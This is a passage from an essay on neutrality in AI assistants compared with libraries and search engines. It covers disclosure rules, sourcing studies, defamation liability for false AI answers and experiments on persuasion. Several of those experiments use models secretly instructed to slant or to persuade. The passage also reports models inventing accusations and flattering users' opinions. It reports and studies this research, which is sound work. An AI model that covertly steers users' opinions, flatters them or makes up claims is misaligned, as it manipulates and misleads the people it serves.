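The same three groups think the FTC's disclosure route makes matters worse. The government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, but a developer forced to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be saying something it probably doesn't believe. Under the ALA's distinction between directional and prejudicial labels, "this assistant has instructions to argue against rent control" is directional because it helps a tenant judge the answer, while "this assistant sacrifices accuracy to ideology" is prejudicial because it passes judgment on the answer itself.

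The groups prefer disclosures that don't require such a verdict. A model card could describe a model in a standard form, like a nutrition label. Companies could also publish the standing instructions they give their assistants, a step that 89% of participants in a 2026 study supported to some degree. The instructions already exist, so publishing them doesn't force anyone to take a position. Disclosures might later include scores on standard tests, but the groups think today's tests are too unreliable to be compulsory.

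Publishing the instructions would expose the slant in the landlords' association's housing chatbot, because that slant is in the instructions. It would do little to expose a slant that comes from training. A developer could publish short, fair instructions for a model that still argues more carefully against rent control than for it. Outsiders would have to test the model's answers to find that slant.

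### Honest judgement and accuracy

Grimmelmann's loyalty test suggests a narrower rule than the FTC's, under which a company would be at fault for misleading users about its own judgement but not for judging incorrectly. American securities law already treats opinions this way. In a 2015 case about the healthcare company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's statement to investors isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. An executive who gives an opinion they don't hold, however, has made a false statement.

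In *Search King*, the court decided that nobody could prove a PageRank false. Grimmelmann would instead ask whether Google honestly thought the site deserved the lower score. Google would probably have passed that test, because a site that sells links on the strength of its ranking gives Google a reason to distrust that ranking. A company would fail the test if it lowered a rival's score while its own engineers rated the site highly.

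The table applies both approaches to an assistant that its developer advertises as objective.

| What the developer does about rent control | Grimmelmann's test | The FTC's proposed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the evidence is mixed, but trains the model to call the policy a success | Disloyal | Probably deceptive |
| Sincerely thinks the policy works, and trains the model to say so | Loyal | Possibly deceptive, if users expect something else |
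| Tells users prominently that the assistant argues for tenants | Loyal | Probably not deceptive |
| Doesn't know that the model exaggerates the policy's benefits | Not disloyal | Not deceptive, if the cause is a technical limit |

The two approaches differ mainly in the second row, where the FTC's example about historical injustices partly belongs. A developer misleads people if it knows what the records show and trains the model to report something else. But if it trains the model to include important events that it thinks the usual account leaves out, it is giving an honest view of history, even if the commissioners disagree with that view. The FTC's wording covers both cases. Grimmelmann's test would separate them, so the government could punish the developer in the first case without deciding whose history is right.

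As in Foundem's case, an investigator would need the company's records to find out what it believed. Sincerity is an adequate standard for how much weight an answer gives to displaced tenants and unbuilt flats, because the government should not decide that. But a sincerity standard would not help a tenant who pays an unlawful rent increase because an honest company's assistant got the limit wrong. That tenant would have to rely on the ordinary law of liability for false statements.

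## What changes when a system writes the answer in place of listing sources?

When an AI assistant writes an answer in its own words, it may be the answer's only author. This is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about assistants from the older disputes, because librarians and search companies argued about how to choose among other people's works.

Because the assistant writes the answer, the reader also gets one account with no others beside it, can't see what was left out, and has to judge from the wording how much each point matters. The next person who asks may get a different account, and if somebody finds a mistake, there is no single item to remove, as there would be with a library book. How much is lost depends partly on what people used to do with lists of sources, and they often did less with them than critics of AI search assume.

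### The case against a single answer

In 2021 Google was promoting language models that would answer questions as an expert does, instead of listing pages. The information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a reply that summer, as Shah recalls in *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?* (2024). In *Situating Search* (2022), they argue that people search for many purposes and that a direct answer serves only some of them. It suits someone who wants to know the height of Mount Fuji but is much less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

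In one of their examples, a person at risk of eviction types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has pages on this from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and organizations that prey on people in trouble. A list of results gives the searcher some idea of what kinds of help exist. A model might blend several pages into one paragraph and link to one or two, and the searcher would never learn about the rest.

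The list is obviously flawed too, because it includes the predatory organizations. Shah and Bender accept that search engines that show misinformation next to credible sources aren't good enough. But they don't think flagging a question as controversial and summarizing a range of views would help much, since readers also need to know how much support each view has and what sort of source it comes from. They want tools that help people tell sources apart.

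They also worried that an answer sounds more final than a list. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with an extract naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Giving any answer implied that some language is the ugliest. A false answer can also leave people stuck, whereas someone who opens a bad search result can go back and try the next one.

The technical part of Shah and Bender's argument is out of date. They wrote that language models do no reasoning, and that only "science-fiction level advances" would let one replace a human specialist who knows what to ask. They imagined someone looking for a 24-hour nurse line who doesn't realize that the right number depends on their health insurance. Today's assistants can ask about the insurance before they answer. But the argument about eviction doesn't depend on models being weak, since someone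 who reads an accurate paragraph about three charities may still not learn that nine others exist.

In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender defended some "friction", meaning effort that gives people a chance to question an answer or rethink what they are looking for. Bender wrote in *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024) that chatbots rupture the relationship between author and reader. Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, made a similar complaint, saying that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

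### The case for an answer

A list of sources helps only people who can judge it. In *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, Caulfield argues that people of any age can learn, often without much training, to read a results page as a whole and pick out the sources that fit their needs. He also regrets that hardly anyone teaches this skill. A tenant with a court hearing tomorrow has no time for that training, and may get more from one clear paragraph than from ten links to pages full of legal terms.

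Some evidence for this comes from Shah and Bender's own article, *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, which describes a study of 89 adults who looked for health information, some with help from a conversational agent. Among people with low health literacy, 33% found a clinical trial that met certain criteria when they used the agent, and none did with the ordinary search engine alone. The study was small, and it is better evidence for conversation than for written summaries because the agent guided people's searches. It still shows that a list of results can fail the people who most need help.

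Answers also save time. The same article cites a survey of more than 1,300 online workers in which 61% couldn't imagine a search engine that gave up speed for better results. An assistant can also take follow-up questions. *Information farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) compares the change to the invention of agriculture, because people put less effort into moving between sources and more into shaping what they get from the conversation.

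Follow-up questions partly address the problem in the eviction example. Someone who suspects that a paragraph on rent control has left out the tenants' side can ask for it and get a good account in seconds. But a list of sources may show that side even to people who didn't suspect it was missing, and they need it most.

### Do people still reach the sources?

Whether a written answer cuts people off from sources depends on how often they open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The researchers collected 68,879 different Google searches and reran them in April to see what the results pages contained. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

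| What people did after the search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the whole drop in clicks. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and people who ask simple questions may click less anyway. Some summaries may also have changed between March and April. The 1% figure is harder to attribute to these factors, because 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources and people almost never opened them.

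But even before summaries, most people didn't open several pages on a topic like rent control and compare them. When there was no summary, only 15% of visits led to a click on a result. Across all the searches, about two-thirds ended with the person going elsewhere on Google or leaving without using any of the links.

People who use assistants directly report more clicking. In Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This isn't comparable with Pew's 1%, which counts visits instead of people, and people may overstate how often they check. A second survey, in Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), found that trust in an answer depends on which news organizations it cites. If so, many readers take a familiar name as a sign of quality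 without opening the article, so it is important that the article supports the claim.

American courts have so far done little to help publishers with falling traffic. A federal judge ruled for Google against both Chegg and Penske Media, Rao reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026).

### Do the sources support the answer?

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added to the broadcaster's reporting.

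They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Results varied a good deal between assistants.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

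When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as a news report, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Radio France's name would have given a reader who didn't click the link a bad reason to trust the answer.

The 31% includes answers that gave no sources at all, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The raters worked for organizations in dispute with AI companies over the use of their reporting. They told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led the assistants to poorly matched sources. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have learned more from a page of search results. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses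 with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The figures describe free products from mid-2025 and would be a poor guide to the best assistants now.

The differences between questions are probably more lasting. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The EBU and BBC concluded that assistants struggle when an answer has to separate facts from opinions and attribute each claim. An answer about whether rent control works has to do both. The assistants rarely avoided hard questions, declining only 17 of 3,113.

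### Omissions

If an AI search tool only summarized Google's top results, a reader could fairly easily find out what it had left out by checking Google's list. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how similar AI search tools' sources are to Google's. They put 1,000 requests for consumer rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, to Google and to four AI search systems. For each request, they compared the websites an AI system cited with those in Google's top ten, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one.

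The average overlap with the sites in Google's top ten ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. Even Gemini, which used Google's own search, averaged 11.1%. This measure makes the lists look more different than they are. If Google's top ten came from ten different sites and an assistant cited only three of them, the overlap would be 30%. But on more than half of the requests, GPT-4o cited no site from Google's top ten.

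The kinds of source differed too. In a separate set of 300 questions about electronics, forums and other social sites made up 34% of Google's results but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. If the same were true of housing, tenants' own accounts of rent control would mostly disappear while newspapers and landlords' websites remained, though this is only a guess because Chen and colleagues studied shopping. Pew Research Center found a smaller difference within Google, where Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15% of the sources in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results.

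Citations may also mislead readers about where an answer came from. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from web pages, asked it for a ranking, and then swapped the names of two products or firms throughout the extracts. Items with well-known names moved an average of 2.6 places in the ranking, compared with 4.6 for obscure ones. The researchers think the model relied more on its training when it already knew the names. The result is only suggestive, because shuffling the extracts moved the items almost as far, by 2.3 places for well-known names and 4.2 for obscure ones. Still, if an assistant was trained on thousands of articles about rent control, the four pages it cites may have had little to do with its answer.

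Page owners can make a model more likely to use their page without making the page more accurate. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) describes an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which language models were given web pages with opposite answers to a question. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the question, and little on whether it had scientific references or a neutral tone. Putting the question at the top of a page made the models noticeably more likely to adopt that page's answer.

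Libraries also leave things out, but a critic can compare a library's catalogue with a list of what publishers issued that year and look for the kind of pattern that Asheim thought would expose a censor. An assistant has no catalogue of the points it might have made about rent control, so a critic has to ask it many questions, write down what it mentions, and work out what is missing.

### Weight in the wording

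A search engine shows how much importance it gives a page mainly by its rank, which anyone can see. In a written answer, much of the emphasis comes from verbs such as "show" and "claim". For example, "Studies show that rent control reduces new building, though supporters claim it keeps tenants in their homes" favours the critics of rent control. If the two effects were swapped and "supporters" became "critics", the sentence would favour the supporters. Both versions could cite the same sources, so someone checking those sources would find nothing wrong with either.

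Errors of this kind are easy to miss because every fact may be right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that three research teams found chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgement, in ways that subtly made conspiracy theories seem legitimate. In the dispute over subject headings, cataloguers could argue about one term for years because it stayed in the catalogue. An assistant's wording is harder to dispute this way because it changes with each answer.

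### Answers that change with the question

When somebody objects to a library book, the review committee reads the same book, but a committee reviewing an assistant's answer might be unable to reproduce it.

Search engines had a milder form of this problem. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* reports that in January 2021 Google displayed different extracts for "when did people come to america" and "when did humans come to america". The first extract implied that only white Europeans counted as people. A person who distrusted it could at least read the other results below it.

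Rewording a question to an assistant may change the conclusion itself. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording" among the faults they want developers to fix, and counts flattering the user's opinion as one form of it. Chen and Chen found that AI search services differ considerably in how much their sources change when somebody rephrases a question or asks it in another language. Two neighbours who ask about rent control, one in English and one in Spanish, could therefore get different evidence without knowing it.

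Because an assistant's answers vary, one person's screenshot is weak evidence of how the assistant treats a subject, although a person with a complaint may have no other record.

### Correcting a model

A library can withdraw an inaccurate book or put a better one next to it, and a search engine can drop a page from its index. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) points out that these remedies assume the content already exists. An AI developer has to prevent or redirect a bad answer as the model produces it.

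The developer has several ways to correct a false answer, each with drawbacks. Deleting the answer from one user's history does nothing for the next user. A filter that blocks a person's name will also block true statements about that person. Further training might remove the error, but it can also change answers on other subjects. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) asks which of these should count as a timely correction: removing the answer, adding a note to it, or changing the model so the error doesn't recur. A rule written for websites would probably accept removal, which is the least useful of the three for an AI assistant.

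If the assistant searches the web, somebody may be able to fix the source instead, but that can put the burden on the wrong person. In October 2021, Google's summary of a University of Utah page told people to respond to a seizure with actions the page had listed under "Do not". According to *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, the fix apparently came from the university, which replaced its correct list with a link to a video.

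One advantage of models over library shelves is that a developer's correction reaches every user at once, while an outdated legal guide can stay in hundreds of libraries for years.

### Who is liable for a false answer?

American law treats an author differently from a website that carries the author's words. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. If a blog falsely accuses a landlord of illegal evictions, the landlord can sue the blogger but not the search engine that listed the blog. The protection doesn't cover anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

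An assistant that writes the accusation itself seems to fit those words. In *Authorbots*, Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) think immunity depends on where the claim came from. If the model invented it, the developer probably has no immunity. If the model restated a claim from its training text, the developer probably does, because courts have usually treated summarizing other people's claims as ordinary publishing. They acknowledge that most commentators, including the main drafters of Section 230, expect the law to protect chatbot developers less than this. They also note that people at the company choose training material and rate the model's replies, which might weaken the developer's position by making it partly responsible for the content.

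Many errors will fall between invention and summary. A model might attach one landlord's conviction to another landlord's name, combining sourced details into an accusation found in no source. In a German case, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies, and made connections that were in none of the cited pages. The Regional Court of Munich granted a temporary injunction because it considered the overview Google's own content rather than a list of results, as Moody reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

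Even if an American developer loses immunity, the person suing still has to prove defamation. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Grimmelmann's *The Defamation Machine* (2024) separates the question of whether an AI system can mean anything from the question of whether it can know anything. He adds that the law already treats corporations as human enough to commit defamation, so it could treat computers the same way. A simpler approach is to ask what the company's employees knew, especially after somebody complained.

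No one has yet shown that this will work in an American court. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. In July 2026 the company failed to have his case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving what Google knew, which draws on what the company's own chatbot allegedly disclosed.

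The James Madison Institute article would keep Section 230 protection for most answers, with an exception when the model invented the claim without prompting from the user, the victim suffered real harm and gave the company detailed notice, and the company failed to act within a reasonable time. This would protect developers from people who trick a model into libel and then sue. But the notice condition may be hard for victims to meet, because an assistant's answers go privately to other people. A landlord can find a false blog post by searching for their own name, but may not learn of an assistant's accusation until several tenants have turned down the flat.

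These rules do little for neutrality. Neither a slanted paragraph about rent control nor a wrong figure for the legal rent increase defames anyone, and American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for bad advice. The law may therefore treat the assistant as an author yet give a tenant who relied on the figure little claim against it.

### How much of this is new?

The difference between writing an answer and pointing to sources is partly one of degree. Librarians have long written annotated reading lists, and encyclopedias answer questions in a single voice. Search engines also began answering questions well before chatbots did. Several of Shah and Bender's most striking examples, including Kannada and the seizure advice, come from extracts that Google displayed in 2021. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* dates the loss of trust to those extracts, because a search engine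 that puts a sentence under a question is presenting it as the answer, even if somebody else wrote every word. AI search still points to other people's work.

| Difference | Earlier example | What a written answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| The system is the author | Google pairs an extract with a question | Claims that no source contains |
| No alternatives alongside | People open the top result and stop | Other views may appear only on request |
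| Unseen omissions | Books that a library never bought | No catalogue to check |
| Weight in the wording | Annotated reading lists and subject headings | New wording in every answer |
| Variation | Results that depend on location or phrasing | Different conclusions, not only a different order |
| Correction | A misleading extract | Often no stored text to remove |

The loss of alternatives seems the easiest difference to exaggerate. Pew's figures suggest that most people rarely used the alternatives they had, and a developer can restore them by showing a list of sources beside the answer. Wording that gives some views more weight than others is an old problem, but it now occurs on a much larger scale.

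The change in authorship is harder to dismiss. An extract can mislead, but a reader who opens the page can find the sentence and read it in context. When a model combines five pages into a new claim, as in the Munich case, a reader can open all five and still not find the claim. *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation* (Sundin, 2025) argues that library studies must rethink what it means by a source for reasons like this. Variation and correction also remain as differences, because librarians and regulators both relied on a fixed object to examine, whether a book, a catalogue or a results page.

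The size of these differences depends on how the developer builds the assistant. An assistant that quotes named authors and links each claim to its source passage works much like a librarian who shows the reader marked passages in a book. If it answers from training alone, the reader has no passage to check, and a tenant who doubts its answer about rent control has to research the question from the beginning.

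## Do written answers move opinion more than rankings do?

Search neutrality won support partly because people feared that whoever controlled the rankings could sway opinion, and even elections. People now have the same fear about AI assistants. Researchers have reported shifts of 20% or more from biased search rankings, 21 percentage points from one conversation with a chatbot, and 1 point from eight weeks of hidden argument. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured different things in different people.

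The experiments also tested different kinds of influence. An assistant could turn a tenant against rent control because somebody told it to persuade people, or because its training left it with an unintended slant. It could also do so by writing only true, fairly worded sentences but leaving out the tenants who kept their homes. Most of the experiments used systems that somebody had deliberately biased, so they are better evidence of what a manipulator could do than of an assistant's everyday faults.

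### Biased rankings

The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on rankings in 2015, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*. For four of them, they loaded a mock search engine with 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. American participants read short biographies of the two candidates, chose one, searched for up to 15 minutes and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. The largest of these four experiments had 2,100 participants in three groups of 700.

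| Pages at the top of the results | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 317 | 489 |
| Favoured Abbott | 316 | 228 |
| Favoured neither | 333 | 377 |

Epstein and Robertson measured this as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in people choosing the candidate their ranking favoured. The number of people doing so rose from 701 to 961 across the two biased groups, or by 37.1%. Three small laboratory experiments gave figures between 36.7% and 63.3%. The figure fell to 10.6% in the fifth experiment, which involved 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well, in India during the 2014 national election.

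Few participants seemed to notice the bias, and those who did changed their opinions at least as much as the rest. But the researchers only asked whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some who noticed. They also couldn't rule out that the effect wore off quickly.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds up the effects of manipulations in opposite directions, although a real manipulator would push only one way. In the first laboratory experiment, Gillard gained 14 votes in the group shown rankings that favoured her and Abbott gained one in his, which together gave a figure of 48%. By Zweig's count, the Indian rankings moved only 2% to 4% of participants towards the favoured candidate. The widely quoted 80% is for moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and checking enough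 subgroups will turn up an extreme result by chance.

The measure is easier to defend as a guide to election margins. A voter who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so if undecided voters start out evenly split, a figure of 37% means the margin among them changes by about 37 points. It doesn't mean that 37% of people changed their minds; the net shift in the large American experiment was about 19% of participants.

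None of this shows that Google manipulated an election. Epstein later estimated that search bias might have affected 2.6 million to 10.4 million votes in 2016, but experts told PolitiFact that the estimate relied on too many unexplained assumptions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had looked into Epstein's findings and considered the method flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019).

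### What Google showed and what people chose

Robertson, Green and colleagues later studied real searches in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). They asked Americans to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, analysed results from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

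The researchers scored news sites from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared. They then compared the sites that strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw with the sites they chose. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average scores.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
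| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The two camps differed more in what they chose than in what Google showed them. Much of the small gap in the results came from who was searching and which words they typed. Someone who searches for "rent control disasters" will get different pages from someone who searches for "rent control success stories", even if Google treats both people alike.

The study didn't test whether the results changed anyone's opinion, so it doesn't contradict the 2015 experiments. It also doesn't show that Google's rankings were even-handed, because the gap in the first row would have been zero if Google had given everybody the same slanted list. The researchers scored whole sites, so they couldn't detect a slanted article on a mainstream site.

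The study matters for assistants mostly because it attributes so much to choice. A partisan can skip the pages they dislike in a list, but a single written answer gives them less to choose from, which could expose them to the other side's case or to the assistant's own slant.

### An answer on top of a ranking

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing rankings and answers together. In one experiment, 421 Americans saw a biased ranking of search results about the same Australian election, and some also saw a box above the results with an answer biased the same way. In this experiment and a second one, answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%. The boxes could also reduce search time and the number of results people clicked, so a box may replace some of their reading instead of adding to its effect.

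In another experiment, participants questioned a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and heard answers with no list of results. A single biased answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. Rankings of the same unfamiliar candidates produced shifts about as large. But the answer boxes contained blunt statements such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", which an assistant trained to avoid taking sides would be unlikely to write.

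### Assistants with a political slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. They randomly gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. They used hidden instructions to create the slants and didn't tell participants about the slants until afterwards.

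One task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most people began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Even so, Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to conservative positions than those who talked to the neutral one.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and the model commented on their plans. On average, Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, so a warning label might not protect people.

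The neutral model provides the experiment's closest test of unintended slant. It declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. Yet it moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the subjects that liberals usually support, including multifamily housing. That could be a slant, or participants could have learned what multifamily housing was and liked it. Fisher and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because they had no group that read a carefully balanced account.

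### Assistants told to persuade

The largest effects come from models instructed to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models and people argue for British policy positions in live text chats. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world champion debaters, who could win up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, AI raised agreement by about 14 points and elite debaters by about 8.

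The models seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more material. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, that number fell to about 12 and the models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

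Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant changes public opinion should therefore not rely on a survey taken right after the chat.

Participants in such experiments also have to stay for the whole argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in ordinary use. They built an assistant, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and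 some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point. The true effect of the hidden argument could be zero, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. However, a more sensitive three-question measure did detect a small effect.

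The hidden argument had a weak effect partly because it rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the assistant wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who did encounter the argument, the researchers estimated its effect at less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in the effect. By contrast, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts.

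This is reassuring about an assistant that slips politics into a chat about household budgets, but less so when a tenant asks whether rent control works, because the tenant has raised the subject and wants a full answer.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues fits the tenant's case better. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) more than the balanced version, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial difference was nearly half the 0.36 effect of the open conversation about basic income. Because the comparison group also got an answer, this result comes closer than the others to measuring what a slant adds to the effect of learning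 about a subject.

### Why the results don't line up

Some of the results can be put into the same unit, the percentage of people who moved towards the side the system favoured.

| Experiment | Comparison | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, unfamiliar Australian candidates | Balanced ranking | About 19 points |
| Biased ranking, familiar Indian candidates | Same people before searching | About 4 points |
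| Open conversation about basic income | Chat about another subject | 21 points |
| Hidden argument about basic income | Unmodified assistant | 1 point |

This table could support the claim that answers and rankings move opinion about equally, or that either moves it several times more than the other, depending on which rows are compared. The effects in the two ranking experiments differ by a factor of about five, probably in large part because the Indian voters already knew the candidates.

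Participants' starting views also differed. About half of the people in the Australian experiment already preferred the candidate their ranking favoured, so they couldn't switch to that candidate. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so more people could be won over. The 14 points in the debating experiment don't belong in the table because they measure average movement on a 100-point scale, where a person can go from 20 to 34 and still oppose the policy.

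None of these experiments tested an assistant that only omits information. The ranking experiments came closest, because people spent most of their time on the first page of results and many effectively missed what was further down. If people are persuaded by the number of claims they read, leaving out one side's claims could shift opinion even when every sentence is accurate, but these experiments haven't shown that.

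### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would start with one question, such as whether rent control works, and one set of source pages. Researchers would randomly assign people to see either a ranked list of those pages or an answer written from them. Each format would need a balanced version and a version slanted against rent control, and independent readers would need to check that the slant was about equally strong in both formats. The researchers could then compare how much the slant changed people's opinions in each format.

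To cover the other kinds of influence, researchers would add an answer that omits the evidence on displaced tenants but is otherwise fair, and ordinary answers from several assistants given no political instructions. They should let participants stop reading, click or ask follow-up questions as they normally would, and survey them again some weeks later. They should also test what participants learned, because a well-informed reader's change of mind isn't evidence of a fault.

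The experiment would have to be large. If the true difference between two groups were 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they asked everyone's opinion beforehand. They would then have to find out how often people ask such questions. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

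## What would viewpoint diversity mean inside one answer?

A library can put a book in favour of rent control next to a book against it, and a search engine can list pages from both sides. An assistant that writes one answer has to fit both cases into a few paragraphs or leave one out. If it includes both, it must also decide how much space to give each and whether to comment on how strong they are.

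A developer who measures viewpoint diversity by counting the views in an answer may miss part of it. Libraries had this problem when they tried counting a related kind of diversity in their collections.

### Diversity audits in libraries

In the 2010s some librarians began to audit their collections by hand, sampling books from the shelves and counting how many featured people of a particular race, religion, disability or sexuality. Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms in the Stacks*, report that the big book distributors began selling automated versions in 2021. Auditing a children's section by hand could take months, while the distributors promised that their tools would cover a whole collection in weeks or days.

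The tools depend heavily on subject headings, which can be poor evidence of what is in a book. The Library of Congress headings for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* include African American women and slavery, but the book trade's own codes list it only as literary and popular fiction. For *Fun Home*, a graphic memoir by the lesbian cartoonist Alison Bechdel, the trade codes include LGBTQ+ comics, but the Library of Congress headings mention only cartoonists and comics. A tool that uses only one of these systems could miss one of the books.

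The audits also record who wrote each book and who it is about, but not what it argues. Two books that reach opposite conclusions about rent control can have the same subject heading, and twenty books on housing by writers of many backgrounds could all favour rent control. Some libraries have nevertheless used their audits to answer the charge that their collections lean progressive, though an audit of identities is weak evidence on that point.

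Walsh and colleagues surveyed 99 librarians and interviewed 14. Many of the librarians found the tools convenient, but the researchers concluded that the audits oversimplify people's identities and miss what a particular community needs. The distributors also have an interest in the result, because they supply lists of books to fill the gaps and usually sell those books.

Counting the sides in a written answer would have a similar weakness. "Supporters claim that rent control helps tenants, but studies show that it reduces building" mentions both sides, but few supporters would recognise their case in it. A better test would be to ask supporters of a view whether the answer represents it fairly.

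### Would each side call the answer fair?

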